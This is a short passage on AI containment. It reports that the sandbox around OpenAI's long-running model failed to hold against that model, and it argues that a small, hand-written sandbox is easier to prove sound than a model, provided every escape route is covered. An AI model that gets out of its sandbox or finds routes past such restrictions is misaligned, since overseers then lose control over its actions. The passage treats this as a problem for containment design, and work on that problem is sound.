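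A restriction also has to hold against the system inside it, and the sandbox around OpenAI's long-running model failed to do so. Engineers have a better chance of proving that a sandbox has no holes than that a model has no defects, because people write the sandbox by hand and can keep it small. But the proof has to cover every route out, including any that a more capable model might discover.
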